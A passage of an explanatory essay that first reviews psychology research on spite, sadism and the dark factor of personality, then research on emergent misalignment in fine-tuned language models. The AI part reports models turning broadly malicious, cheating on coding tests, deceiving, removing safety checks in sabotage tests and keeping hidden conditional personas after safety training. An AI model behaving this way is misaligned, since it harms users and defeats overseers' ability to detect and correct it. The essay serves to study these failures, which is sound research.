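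Affective dissonance is nearly the same as sadism, and it could plausibly link the other traits. Someone who enjoys seeing people upset has an extra reason to manipulate them, belittle a rival, or take revenge when it isn't otherwise worth the trouble. Each trait could still have its own origin, and this enjoyment could connect them without causing them all.

Gojković and colleagues found a cohesive network with many connections and two main axes. A common cause would also produce many connections, so this finding fits either account. They had no separate questionnaire for spitefulness, so they could not test the link between spite and sadism. *A network analysis of the associations between the dark triad* examined 359 Hungarians living in Serbia and included tests of emotional intelligence and emotion recognition. The dark triad formed its own cluster, and psychopathy and narcissism connected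 it to the rest of the network. Which trait appears to be the link depends partly on what else the researchers measure.

### Does D predict how people change?

If the dark factor (D) causes dark traits, D at one time should predict how the traits develop afterwards. The main test is the four-year follow-up of the German panel, which Zettler, Moshagen and Hilbig analysed first. Horsten and colleagues reanalysed the data, leaving each trait's own questions out of D, and found that earlier D's correlations with later traits ranged from 0.30 for self-interest to 0.76 for psychopathy.

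Predicting a trait's later level is easier than predicting its change. If nobody's personality had changed between 2014 and 2018, D in 2014 would have predicted spitefulness in 2018 as well as it matched spitefulness in 2014. To test whether D predicts change, researchers have to account for the earlier level of spitefulness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that D and spitefulness correlate at 0.80 in 2014 and that spitefulness correlates at 0.75 with itself four years later. If D has no further influence, its correlation with later spitefulness should be 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. A higher correlation would mean that D helps predict how spitefulness will change.

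By this standard, the best evidence that D is a cause is that it often predicted a trait about as well as the trait's own earlier score did. If D had no further influence on the trait, its predictions should have been worse. But D may do well because it draws on many more questions than any one trait, and so measures the same tendencies with less noise. The traits may also influence each other. If sadism in 2014 makes people more spiteful by 2018, any score that includes sadism will predict the rise in spite.

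The fact that D and the traits changed together is even weaker evidence that D causes them, since any good summary of the traits would change with them. The panel also lost 791 of its 1,261 members. The reanalysis assumes that dropout depended only on the answers people had already given, which may be wrong if those who became more hostile were less willing to fill in another long survey.

Two waves of data cannot separate lasting differences between people from changes within them, which takes at least three. Research on mental disorder has compared common-cause and mutual-influence explanations in this way, and mutual influence did better.

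### What removing the common part would do

The accounts disagree about what would happen if someone intervened.

| Account | A treatment lowers the common part | A treatment lowers only sadism |
|---|---|---|
| D causes the traits | Spite and sadism both fall | Spite stays the same |
| D is low Honesty-Humility | Greed and deceit fall most, spite and sadism less | Spite stays the same |
| The bifactor model produces D | There is no single thing to lower, so the effect depends on what the treatment really changes | Unclear |
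| The traits form a network | There is no single thing to lower, but weakening a central trait weakens its neighbours | Spite falls, if sadism feeds it |

People high in Honesty-Humility have, by definition, less desire to gain at others' expense. But the trait doesn't cover harm that brings no gain, so a treatment aimed at it could leave much malice behind.

For the network, suppose that spite and sadism each have a strength of 3 from their own sources and each adds half of its strength to the other:

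spite = 3 + 0.5 × sadism

sadism = 3 + 0.5 × spite

Sadism and spite both settle at 6. If a treatment then held sadism at zero, spite would fall to 3 without being treated itself. The remaining 3 comes from spite's own source, which doesn't depend on sadism. If D caused both traits and they had no effect on each other, the same treatment would leave spite at 6. In a network, treating one well-chosen trait could therefore weaken several, but abolishing them all would also mean dealing with each trait's own source.

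The strongest evidence that removing D would remove the malice comes from Hilbig et al. (2022), who found that D alone is enough to represent the social preferences in dark traits, meaning how people weigh their own payoffs against other people's. Differences between people in the weight b therefore seem to come from what the traits share.

Hilbig et al. subtracted D statistically, which amounts to comparing people who have the same D score, without lowering anyone's D. If the traits formed a network in which they reinforced each other, people with the same D score would also have about the same overall level of those traits. What was left of each trait after subtracting D could then look just as harmless as it would if D were a common cause. To tell a common cause from a network, researchers have to change one trait and then measure the others.

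## Do spite and sadism change together in people?

Sadism seems to be more distinct from D than spite is. In the German panel, D accounted for 44% of the variation in spite four years later, but only 28% in sadism. The rest includes measurement noise and real change over the four years, so not all of it is specific to either trait. The D70 questionnaire results fit this pattern, since only sadism kept a specific factor.

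Part of the gap may come from the questionnaires. Gómez-Leal, Fernández-Berrocal and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Tetrad*, gave 1,149 Spanish adults nine statements about sadism, each rated from 1 to 5. The average total was 13.9, against a minimum of 9, so most people disagreed with nearly everything. Sadism still correlated at 0.71 with psychopathy. Noise in both scales lowers this correlation, and the usual correction divides it by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities (how consistently each scale's questions measure the same thing). The reliability of the sadism scale was 0.86, and that of the three dark triad scales ranged from 0.67 to 0.77. The corrected correlation is therefore between 0.71 / √(0.86 × 0.77) = 0.87 and 0.71 / √(0.86 × 0.67) = 0.94. This leaves 12% to 24% of the real variation in sadism unrelated to psychopathy.

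Sadism also correlated with Machiavellianism (0.42) and narcissism (0.29), but among people with the same psychopathy score, these correlations drop to about 0.11 and 0.07. We would expect this if psychopathy were close to D itself, but also if psychopathy were the trait that connects sadism to the other traits in a network.

Gómez-Leal and colleagues then sorted the participants into groups. They started with each person as a separate group and repeatedly merged the two most similar groups until five remained. One group was high in narcissism, one was high in Machiavellianism, one was close to average on all four traits, one was low on all four, and one, with 77 people, was well above average on all four. No group stood out for sadism alone. This method produces groups even when scores vary smoothly, so the groups aren't evidence of natural types. But they do suggest that a clinic for sadists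 would mostly see people who are also callous and manipulative. The researchers did not measure spitefulness, so it is unclear whether these patients would also be spiteful.

### Sadism and vindictiveness as separate themes

The original model of D had one specific factor for each questionnaire, so its "specific part of sadism" depended on the questions the sadism questionnaire happened to include. Bader, Hartung and Hilbig (2021), in *Themes of the dark core of personality*, ignored the questionnaires' labels and looked for groups of statements whose ratings still correlated after accounting for D.

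Bader and colleagues used a slightly modified version of Lewis Goldberg's "bass-ackwards" procedure. The researcher extracts one factor from all the statements, then starts again and extracts two, then three, and so on. At each step she correlates the new factors with the previous ones to see how the broad factor splits into narrower ones. She stops when further splits no longer give reliable or meaningful factors. Bader and colleagues found a very strong general factor and five themes, which they named after reading the statements in each. Hartung, Bader and colleagues describe the themes in *Age and Gender Differences in Socially Aversive (“Dark”) Personality Traits* and match them to the parts of D's definition.

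| Theme | Meaning | Part of D's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Callousness | Lack of concern for others | Disregarding harm |
| Deceitfulness | Tendency to deceive | Accepting harm |
| Sadism | Tendency to inflict harm for personal gain | Provoking harm |
| Vindictiveness | Tendency to seek retaliation | Provoking harm |
| Narcissistic entitlement | Self-importance and inflated deservingness | Justifying beliefs |

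Hartung and colleagues suggest that this match could be evidence that the psychologists chose good statements for the D questionnaire, but the evidence is fairly weak because the people who named the themes already knew the definition. The more interesting result is that sadism and vindictiveness formed separate themes, although the definition puts them together. If provoking harm were a single disposition, people who agreed with more sadistic statements than their D score predicted should also have agreed with more vindictive statements than predicted, and the two sets of statements should have formed one theme.

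The themes don't quite match spite and sadism as defined here, though. A debt collector who roughs people up because it gets results harms them for personal gain, but he may take no pleasure in it. Vindictiveness covers only the reactive part of spite, the weight b that rises when somebody has behaved badly, so it leaves out the person who scratches a stranger's car for no reason. The split between the themes may therefore partly reflect the difference between harming people for gain and harming them in return.

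### Harming for pleasure and harming at a cost

In most of the behavioural studies of D, the specific parts of the dark traits added little to D's predictions, though sadism is the main exception. In the white-noise experiment by Buckels and colleagues, only sadism predicted who would do tedious work for the chance to hurt an opponent who had done nothing to them.

In another experiment by the same psychologists, students chose between killing bugs in a machine that looked like a grinder, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring pain from ice water. The students didn't know that the machine spared the bugs. Those who scored higher on sadism were more likely to volunteer for the killing, and the sadists who chose it enjoyed their task more than the sadists who chose another job. Killing the bugs brought no money or revenge, so pleasure is the natural explanation.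 But bugs are a poor substitute for people, and squeamishness about toilets or cold water must have affected the choice too.

These results seem to conflict with the finding by Hilbig et al. that D alone is enough to represent the social preferences in dark traits, but both can be right if what is special about sadism shows only when people can see or hear someone suffer. Social preferences in that finding are weights on payoffs. A specific taste for suffering, the s in the formula for sadism, would hardly affect how someone divides points with a stranger they can't see, but it would affect how loudly they blast an opponent with noise.

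Derish's Russian review of research on everyday sadism concludes that the trait is the best predictor of unprovoked aggression, bullying and cyberbullying. Sadism shows most clearly when the victim is innocent, while the best-known experiments on human spite start with an insult, such as an offer of $2 out of $20. When people in the D studies could pay to leave a blameless stranger with less, D correlated with their choices at only 0.22. Based on this research, one would expect a sadist to hurt an innocent person and a spiteful person to hurt someone who had wronged them, even at their own expense.

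Separate experiments on separate people can't show whether the students who would work to blast an innocent opponent with noise are also the ones who would give up a dollar to punish a greedy one. For now, the evidence that spite and sadism are correlated in humans comes mostly from questionnaires in which people describe themselves.

Derish also concludes that the dark core consists mainly of callousness and manipulativeness. If so, the core is closer to indifference than to malice, and making someone less indifferent would make them kinder. But a spiteful or sadistic person already cares what happens to others and wants it to be bad. More concern for others might make that person kinder too, or it might just make them more attentive to what hurts.

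### Getting older

If spite and sadism have a common source, they should rise and fall together over a person's life. Hartung and colleagues studied D and its five themes in 12,501 people aged about 20 to 54. They fitted the same model at each of 35 ages, separately for men and women, giving the most weight to people close to that age. The statements related to D and the themes in nearly the same way at every age, so the averages can be compared across ages. Men scored higher than women throughout. The averages for D and every theme were lower at older ages, so people in their fifties reported less sadism and less vindictiveness than people in their twenties.

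The comparison is between different people, so some of the gap could come from the decades they grew up in. However, the German panel followed the same people, and their average D fell by about a third of a standard deviation in four years. With the invented loadings used earlier, 0.8 for sadism and 0.6 for spite, that fall would lower sadism by 0.8 / 3 = 0.27 standard deviations and spite by 0.20.

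Hartung and colleagues mention several reasons why people may mellow with age. Competitive or hostile behaviour is more useful to someone fighting for a first job or a first partner, and riskier once they have a position or a marriage to lose. Testosterone, which researchers have linked to aggression, also falls with age. Only some of these changes would act on a common source of spite and sadism. A steady job might give a man fewer rivals to get even with, and having children might make him enjoy other people's distress less. His spite and his sadism would then fall in the same years for unrelated reasons, and survey results would look the same as if a common source had weakened.

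If dark traits strengthened one another year after year, as in the network account, their correlations might grow stronger with age. Hartung and colleagues found a steady structure from age 20 to 54, though a network could have settled before people turned 20. Other studies of age used the Dirty Dozen questionnaire and had less consistent results. One found that a single factor fitted younger people better than older ones, which would mean that the traits become less closely related with age. Hartung and colleagues doubt that the Dirty Dozen measures dark personality well.

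Narcissism is the dark trait whose change over time has been studied most, and its parts don't all change together. Young adults' wish for admiration stayed stable in one study that Hartung and colleagues review, and a sense of autonomy rose into old age in another. A third study, which covered 23 years, found that entitlement, vanity and leadership fell between young adulthood and midlife. Overall narcissism also declined in that study, though most participants didn't change reliably. Some of these findings are compatible with D theory, because wanting admiration and valuing autonomy need not hurt anyone. The studies of D haven't tracked spite and sadism separately over time, so people may, for example, lose their taste for cruelty early and their taste for revenge much later or never.

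### Changing people on purpose

Ageing affects everything at once, so a deliberate intervention is a better test. In *Lighten the darkness*, Hudson (2022) asked whether people want to change their dark triad traits and whether exercises for general personality traits would change them. According to *Want to be less selfish, manipulative or impulsive?* (2022) in SMU News, an account from Hudson's university, the exercises for Agreeableness were small acts such as giving charity some money they would normally have spent on themselves, or asking strangers about themselves. After four months, people who did these exercises had lower Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

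Normal ageing can't explain much of this. At the rate of decline in the German panel, D would fall by about 0.03 standard deviations in four months, which would be hard to detect. IFLScience reports that participants became more agreeable, extraverted and emotionally stable, but that Hudson linked the drop in all three dark traits to the agreeableness exercises in particular. If merely taking part had made people look less dark, the other exercises should have lowered dark trait scores about as much.

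Dark triad scores normally come from people's ratings of themselves, so someone who has spent a few months giving money away on a psychologist's instructions may score lower without treating their colleagues any better. They may now see themselves as more generous, or know what answer the psychologist is hoping for. Hudson found slight evidence against this explanation, because the dark traits fell even in people who had said they wanted more of them and had no obvious reason to exaggerate their improvement. But the same people also wanted to become more agreeable, so they may have been pleased to report kinder attitudes. Thomas-Nguyen, in *A Surprising Way to Tamper Ugly Dark Triad Personality Traits*, quotes Hudson's guess that people high in these traits regard their high opinion of themselves, or their willingness to use others, as an asset, which they could do while sincerely wanting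 to be nicer.

The fall in all three traits may not be a fall in D, given the correlations that Gómez-Leal and colleagues found in a Spanish sample. Agreeableness correlated at −0.20 with Machiavellianism, −0.26 with psychopathy, −0.28 with sadism and 0.05 with narcissism. If changes in people followed the differences between people, raising someone's Agreeableness by one standard deviation would lower their psychopathy and sadism by about a quarter of a standard deviation and leave their narcissism almost unchanged, but Hudson's participants became less narcissistic.

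The most likely explanation is that Agreeableness means different things in the two studies. The Spanish questionnaire had only four questions on it, whereas the SMU account includes modesty, which is close to the opposite of narcissism. The exercises could also have affected the three traits in different ways. Giving away money is practice in being less greedy, and listening to a stranger is practice in talking less about oneself. A programme with several kinds of exercise can lower several traits that have no common source, just as a diet and physiotherapy can improve someone's heart and knees over the same four months.

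Hudson's study is encouraging for anyone who wants to lower several dark traits at once, but the dark triad includes neither spite nor sadism. The argument that both would fall is indirect. It relies on psychopathy, which shares a lot with sadism, and on D, which accounts for much of spitefulness. Even if psychopathy and sadism correlate at 0.71, a fall in psychopathy will lower sadism only if the change happened in what the two have in common. A person who became less impulsive would get a lower psychopathy score but might enjoy other people's pain as much as before. Moreover, a reduction at the end of four months is not removal, and the traits may well return when the exercises stop.

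### A trial of spite and sadism

The missing test is an intervention study that measures spite and sadism separately in the same people, using both behavior and self-reports. Researchers could randomly assign people to Hudson's exercises or to equally demanding exercises unrelated to kindness, such as keeping a tidy desk, and test everyone before, just after and some months later.

A test for spite might let participants give up some of their own pay to cut a stranger's bonus that the stranger never hears about, so the stranger loses money without being distressed. A test for sadism might let them give up the same amount to make a stranger sit through an unpleasant noise, without affecting the stranger's pay. Repeating the spite test with a stranger who has just cheated the participant would show whether the exercises reduce baseline spite, the reaction to mistreatment, or both.

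If D is the common cause and the exercises lower it by a third of a standard deviation, then with the invented loadings sadism should fall by 0.27 standard deviations and spite by 0.20. As a rule of thumb, a comparison of two groups needs about 16 × variance / difference² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a fall of 0.20 in spite, that is 16 × 1 / 0.04 = 400 people per group, which is expensive but feasible.

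If both traits fell, that would be only weak evidence for D theory, because the exercises might have worked on each trait separately. The theory also predicts that sadism, which depends more on D, would fall 0.067 standard deviations further than spite. The difference between two standardized scores that correlate at 0.48 has a variance of 2 − 2 × 0.48 = 1.04, so detecting this effect would take 16 × 1.04 / 0.067², or about 3,700 people per group. A trial that large is unlikely, and exercises that happened to reduce sadism slightly more than spite could produce the same result without changing D.

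A smaller trial could be more informative if it lowered people's enjoyment of suffering and nothing else, since a fall in spite would then suggest a network rather than a common cause. In the worked example of a network, spite dropped by half, which a trial with a few dozen people per group could detect. Finding a treatment that narrow would be hard. Teaching people to let insults go might lower the reactive part of spite without directly affecting sadism, which would allow the reverse test of whether sadism falls when spite does.

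## What is the toxic persona found in fine-tuned language models?

Language models are easier to experiment on than people because researchers can fine-tune a model, compare its activations before and after, and steer it while it answers questions. They have done all three to study emergent misalignment, the bad behaviour across many situations that can follow training on a narrow task.

### Insecure code and the teaching-material control

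Jan Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which the assistant supplies code with a security hole that the user didn't ask for and isn't warned about. According to Nature Asia's press release on the paper, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, which the original model rarely did. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. When researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, its answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans.

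One control kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for educational purposes. This training did not make the model broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the code alone can't explain why bad behaviour spread in the main experiment, and whether the user wanted the code also matters.

Later work weakened this result but did not overturn it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version do show significant misalignment when the test questions contain cues from the training prompts. In a similar test described in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers put the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" before the questions. The models trained on the teaching version then gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time, while the original model gave none. The teaching frame seems to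 have limited the bad behaviour to certain contexts.

Emergent misalignment also varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated it in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code raised scores on a deception benchmark by 23 percentage points and on a general misalignment benchmark by 13. But it cites one group that found no emergent misalignment from insecure code in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and another that found little or none in two Qwen3 models after training them to cheat on tasks.

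### From 2.1 million latents to ten

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect isn't specific to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. For example, an obviously wrong answer might tell someone who gets nosebleeds in the sauna to spend more time there, and a subtly wrong one might suggest taking aspirin beforehand. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers from any one area made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than the obviously wrong ones. When asked how to make money quickly, a model trained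 on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank.

The researchers measured misalignment by asking each model 44 questions and having GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 5. Answers graded 4 or 5 counted as misaligned, meaning they showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of parts:

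activations ≈ a₁ × d₁ + a₂ × d₂ + a₃ × d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each a is the amount of that direction present, which is usually zero. A direction and its amount together are called a latent. This autoencoder had 2.1 million latents, of which only 64 could be active on any one word or piece of a word. Wang and colleagues trained it on the middle layer of GPT-4o as it was after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before OpenAI turned it into a chat assistant. They expected the concepts that matter for emergent misalignment to form during pre-training.

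They narrowed down the latents in four steps:

1. They ran each model on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning and calculated the change in each latent's average activation. A latent that averaged 0.3 before and 1.1 after, for example, would have risen by 0.8.
2. They ranked the latents by their average rise across nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and kept the top 1,000. A latent's number is its rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest rise.
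3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents in turn. The vector they added was 40% as long as a typical activation vector. They kept the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment.
4. They tried each of the 40 at 15 strengths and chose the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. The ten latents with the strongest effect on misalignment made up the final set.

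Steering the original model with any of the ten latents made it misaligned, and subtracting the same directions from the misaligned models made them less misaligned. This is much stronger causal evidence than any available for the dark factor (D), because the researchers changed the latents and the behaviour changed as a result. However, OpenAI's summary of the research, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), describes adding a single vector as a "blunt instrument" that can make answers incoherent or cut them short. Subtracting the strongest latent almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

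Of the ten latents, #10 had the most control over misalignment, although nine latents rose more during fine-tuning. The number ten depends partly on the cut-offs. Step 3 could have excluded latents that need a strong push to have any effect or that work only in combination with others.

### What activates latent #10

Wang and colleagues searched a large collection of internet text for the passages that most strongly activated latent #10. Most were toxic speech by morally questionable characters. The OpenAI summary includes three examples. In a wartime transcript, a German pilot laughs about firing on a crowd at a public event and calls it fun. In a fan fiction story, a girl plots to trap Harry Potter into marriage. In another story, a man boasts about a four-step system for getting any woman into bed.

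The pilot is a clear case of sadism as defined here, since he enjoyed the attack. The other two passages are closer to manipulation and narcissism. None of the three shows spite, because nobody gives anything up to hurt someone. Three passages chosen by researchers can't establish what the latent represents, but they suggest that it represents a type of person with several dark traits.

In the chat version of GPT-4o, latent #10 was most active on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules, and on text that users had flagged as offensive. When Wang and colleagues compared 15,000 jailbreak prompts with 15,000 ordinary ones, the latent was most active on jailbreaks that told the model to play a transgressive character, and less active on those that used other tricks, such as a claim to be doing historical research. For a randomly chosen character jailbreak and ordinary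 prompt, latent #10 is more active on the jailbreak 96% of the time. The latent's direction is closest to words about killing, attacks and executions.

When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with latent #10, it answered like a comically evil character. Asked what it would wish for, it chose unlimited control over everyone's lives. They named #10 the "toxic persona" latent because the evidence repeatedly involved characters with consistent traits.

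The rise in latent #10 also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the researchers' main comparison of fine-tuned models. This is less impressive than it sounds, since the latent was chosen for the final ten partly because it rose in nine of those misaligned models. But the comparison included models trained on subtly wrong advice, which were not used in the ranking. When the researchers ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions, #10 still came 58th out of 2.1 million.

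In mixtures of good and bad training data, latent #10 became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Models gave misaligned answers only once 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, or 75% for code. GPT-4o models trained to cheat on coding tests also scored 0% on the 44 questions, but latent #10 was more active in them than in models that hadn't learned to cheat, and they were more deceptive in other tests. The latent can therefore give early warning of problems that the main test misses.

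The toxic persona latent (#10) can also miss misalignment that the test detects. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers and code written by people, some models became slightly incoherent and slightly misaligned. One suggested urinating on the lawn every morning to assert dominance over a trespassing neighbour. Latent #10 was not very active in these models, and harmless human data produced nearly as much of this behaviour as faulty human data. The researchers concluded that the behaviour is probably a different effect from emergent misalignment.

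### What "one persona" leaves out

The paper lists ten latents, of which latent #10 is the strongest. OpenAI's summary describes only one misaligned persona latent in detail, which could make it seem that the researchers found a single feature that makes a model evil.

| Latent | Name | Text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satirical bad advice that encourages reckless schemes |
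| #31 | Sarcasm/satire | Sarcastic tone in reported speech |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic banter |
| #340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from many franchises |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction | Narration in mixed genres |
| #249 | Understatement | Stories that play down something important |
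| #269 | Scathing review | Snarky reviews of entertainment and other experiences |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue |

Six of the ten are related to sarcasm, three of them only loosely. A sarcastic person may give terrible advice without wanting anyone to follow it, so a model playing one could get a high misalignment score without showing any spite or sadism. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the grader to set aside obviously satirical answers, but to do so sparingly and to count anything harmful or evil as misaligned, even if it seemed to be a joke.

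They also checked whether the ten latents represented the same concept. The latents' directions were more similar to each other than those of random latents are, and four of the sarcastic ones (#89, #31, #55 and #340) were the most similar, but none were equivalent.

A single misalignment score can't show whether the latents have different effects, because a wish to rule the world, a racist remark and a tip about selling drugs all count the same. The researchers therefore tested the models on 179 questions covering a wider range of bad behaviour and recorded each kind separately to produce a misalignment profile. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. Steering with the sarcasm/satire latent (#31) did cause factual errors, and latent #55 had the strongest effect on how often the model gave absurd answers.

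The fine-tuned models had different profiles too. Models trained on insecure code were less misaligned in every category. They tended to express a desire for control or violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Models trained on subtly wrong advice recommended fewer illegal acts than those trained on obviously wrong advice. No fine-tuned model's profile matched that of any single latent.

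These differences partly match which latents were active in the models. Models fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice tended to activate two of the sarcasm latents, #31 and #55, and also gave more absurd answers. Models fine-tuned on subtly wrong advice tended to activate the understatement latent (#249). Wang and colleagues call this suggestive and say they have only a limited understanding of how the latents produce behaviour.

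When the researchers repeated the search on a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tests, they also found a "deception" latent, which is active on conversations in which someone lies, and another that is active on descriptions of crimes. The crime latent had the largest effect on how often the model removed safety checks in a test of sabotage. The toxic persona latent also increased this sabotage and made the model invent more facts, but it did not make the model more likely to claim it had used tools it didn't have.

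For spite and sadism, the profiles matter more than the name "toxic persona". If #10 represented malevolence in general, steering with it should have raised every kind of malicious behaviour, but it raised only some. Factual errors need not be malicious, though, so they are a weak test of the idea. The profiles had no category for spite or sadism, so showing whether #10 controls either would take the test described earlier, which varies a victim's payoff and suffering separately.

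Fine-tuning on bad advice also makes some latents less active. Tom Dupré la Tour studied these in OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) and found that many of the most important ones were related to answering questions or giving advice. The latent whose activity fell most, #-1, is active on explanatory, practical writing and on the marker that opens every assistant reply. Restoring it by steering reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Restoring other latents of this kind also reduced misalignment but made the models less coherent.

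Many of the best of these latents caused only limited misalignment when subtracted from the original model. Dupré la Tour concluded that the toxic and sarcastic latents drive misalignment, while the assistant latents protect against it. This complicates any analogy with removing a factor of malevolence, because a model can become less malicious by losing something malicious or by regaining something helpful, and a low misalignment score doesn't distinguish the two.

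### Re-aligning a model

Further training can quickly reverse emergent misalignment. After GPT-4o had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, the misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on about the same amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5%.

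By the definitions used here, this is suppression and may not be removal. On the wider set of questions, every kind of bad behaviour declined, but some had not returned to their original levels after 180 training steps, about five times as many as the main score took to recover. The model re-aligned with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one re-aligned with secure code, and its toxic persona latent fell but did not return to its original level. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in a different area mainly stops the bad behaviour from spreading and leaves more of the original lesson in place. They also warn that light fine-tuning may not fix other types of misalignment.

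A stronger reason for caution comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers to prompts with code-related cues, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string. Since 10,000 examples is over 80 times as many as Wang and colleagues needed, the harmful disposition can evidently survive a lot of good training. This result doesn't show whether researchers can remove it by deleting directions from the model.

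### Characters learned in pre-training

Wang and colleagues think the misaligned personas exist before anyone fine-tunes the model. To predict internet text, a model has to predict what villains, trolls and satirists will write, so it may learn to imitate them. Such characters produce insecure code and bad advice more often than a careful assistant does, so fine-tuning on either strengthens the characters and makes everything else they tend to do more likely.

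They tested part of this explanation by steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent, without fine-tuning it, and measuring how well it predicted the training answers. It became better at predicting all of the wrong-advice datasets and worse at predicting almost all of the correct ones. Fine-tuning rewards better prediction of the training answers, so strengthening the toxic persona is an easy way for the model to fit bad data.

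Reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a score for each answer, led to the same result. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for giving bad advice or insecure code. It became misaligned even though its training included no bad answers written by another model. Its reasoning sometimes referred to playing a character other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". The researchers take these results as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to reach, perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

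Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turn this into a general theory. A chat model's replies are like lines for a character called the Assistant, and each training example is evidence about who that character is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows how this could work:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a malicious character would write this ÷ chance that a helpful one would)

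Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant starts with a 1% chance of being malicious, or odds of 1 to 99. A malicious character would put a security hole in the code half the time, and a helpful one would do so by mistake 2% of the time. One example of insecure code then multiplies the odds of malice by 25, which raises the chance to about 20%. A second raises it to about 86%. But if the user had asked for insecure code for a class, both characters would supply it, say, 90% of the time, so the chance of malice would stay at 1% however many examples there were.

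This explains why the teaching material did not cause broad misalignment. It also makes sense of the ten latents, since malicious characters aren't the only ones who give bad advice. A sarcastic character would be expected to give obviously wrong advice, so training on such advice should strengthen sarcasm more than training on subtly wrong advice, and it did. Fine-tuning does not literally carry out this calculation, though, and the theory doesn't specify how likely each character is to write a given answer, so someone who already knows the result can easily choose probabilities that fit.

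Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the theory is. One of their caveats is about the interpretability evidence, including the work on GPT-4o. Representations left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those that models develop later. If so, researchers will mostly find familiar characters, even if those characters aren't the most important part of the explanation.

A model can also have different characters in different contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. They describe such models as having conditional personas. Because this model is normally harmless and becomes dangerous in contexts such as fishing, it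 would be wrong to say that fine-tuning made a single Assistant persona malicious.

### Persona-model collapse

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that fine-tuning on harmful data also damages a model's ability to tell characters apart and play them consistently. On the selection account, the model can still represent its full range of characters, but now plays the Assistant as a malicious one. If the collapse account is right, the model's representations of the characters have become cruder, and those of "helpful" and "harmful" have started to blend.

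Costa and Vicente tested four models from OpenAI and Alibaba, each in its original form, after training on insecure code and after training on secure code. The models played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. As each character, they answered every question in a 30-question survey about morality ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5.

Insecure code made the answers more extreme. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 73% after insecure code and 48% after secure code. The answers also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente measured consistency as

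robustness = 1 / average standard deviation of repeated answers

Averaged over the four models, robustness fell by 75% after insecure code and by 60% after secure code. A model with these drops would vary its answers four times as much after insecure code as before fine-tuning, and two and a half times as much after secure code. So most of the loss came from fine-tuning in general. But large inconsistencies were more common after insecure code in GPT-4o, which gave ratings at least four points apart for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with two after secure code and none before fine-tuning.

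A general loss of ability doesn't seem to explain this. None of the four models got detectably worse on a broad knowledge test, and GPT-4o never made a mistake when it had to look up a number in a table and answer in the same format as the survey. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-4o chose the most extreme answers 30% of the time before fine-tuning, 27% after training on secure code and 60% after training on insecure code. This result is clearer than the one from the morality survey because secure code had almost no effect here.

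Costa and Vicente also looked inside Qwen3-235B, one of the Alibaba models. They gave it 1,000 characters to play and calculated how many directions in its activations carried the differences between them:

participation ratio = (sum of variances)² / sum of squared variances

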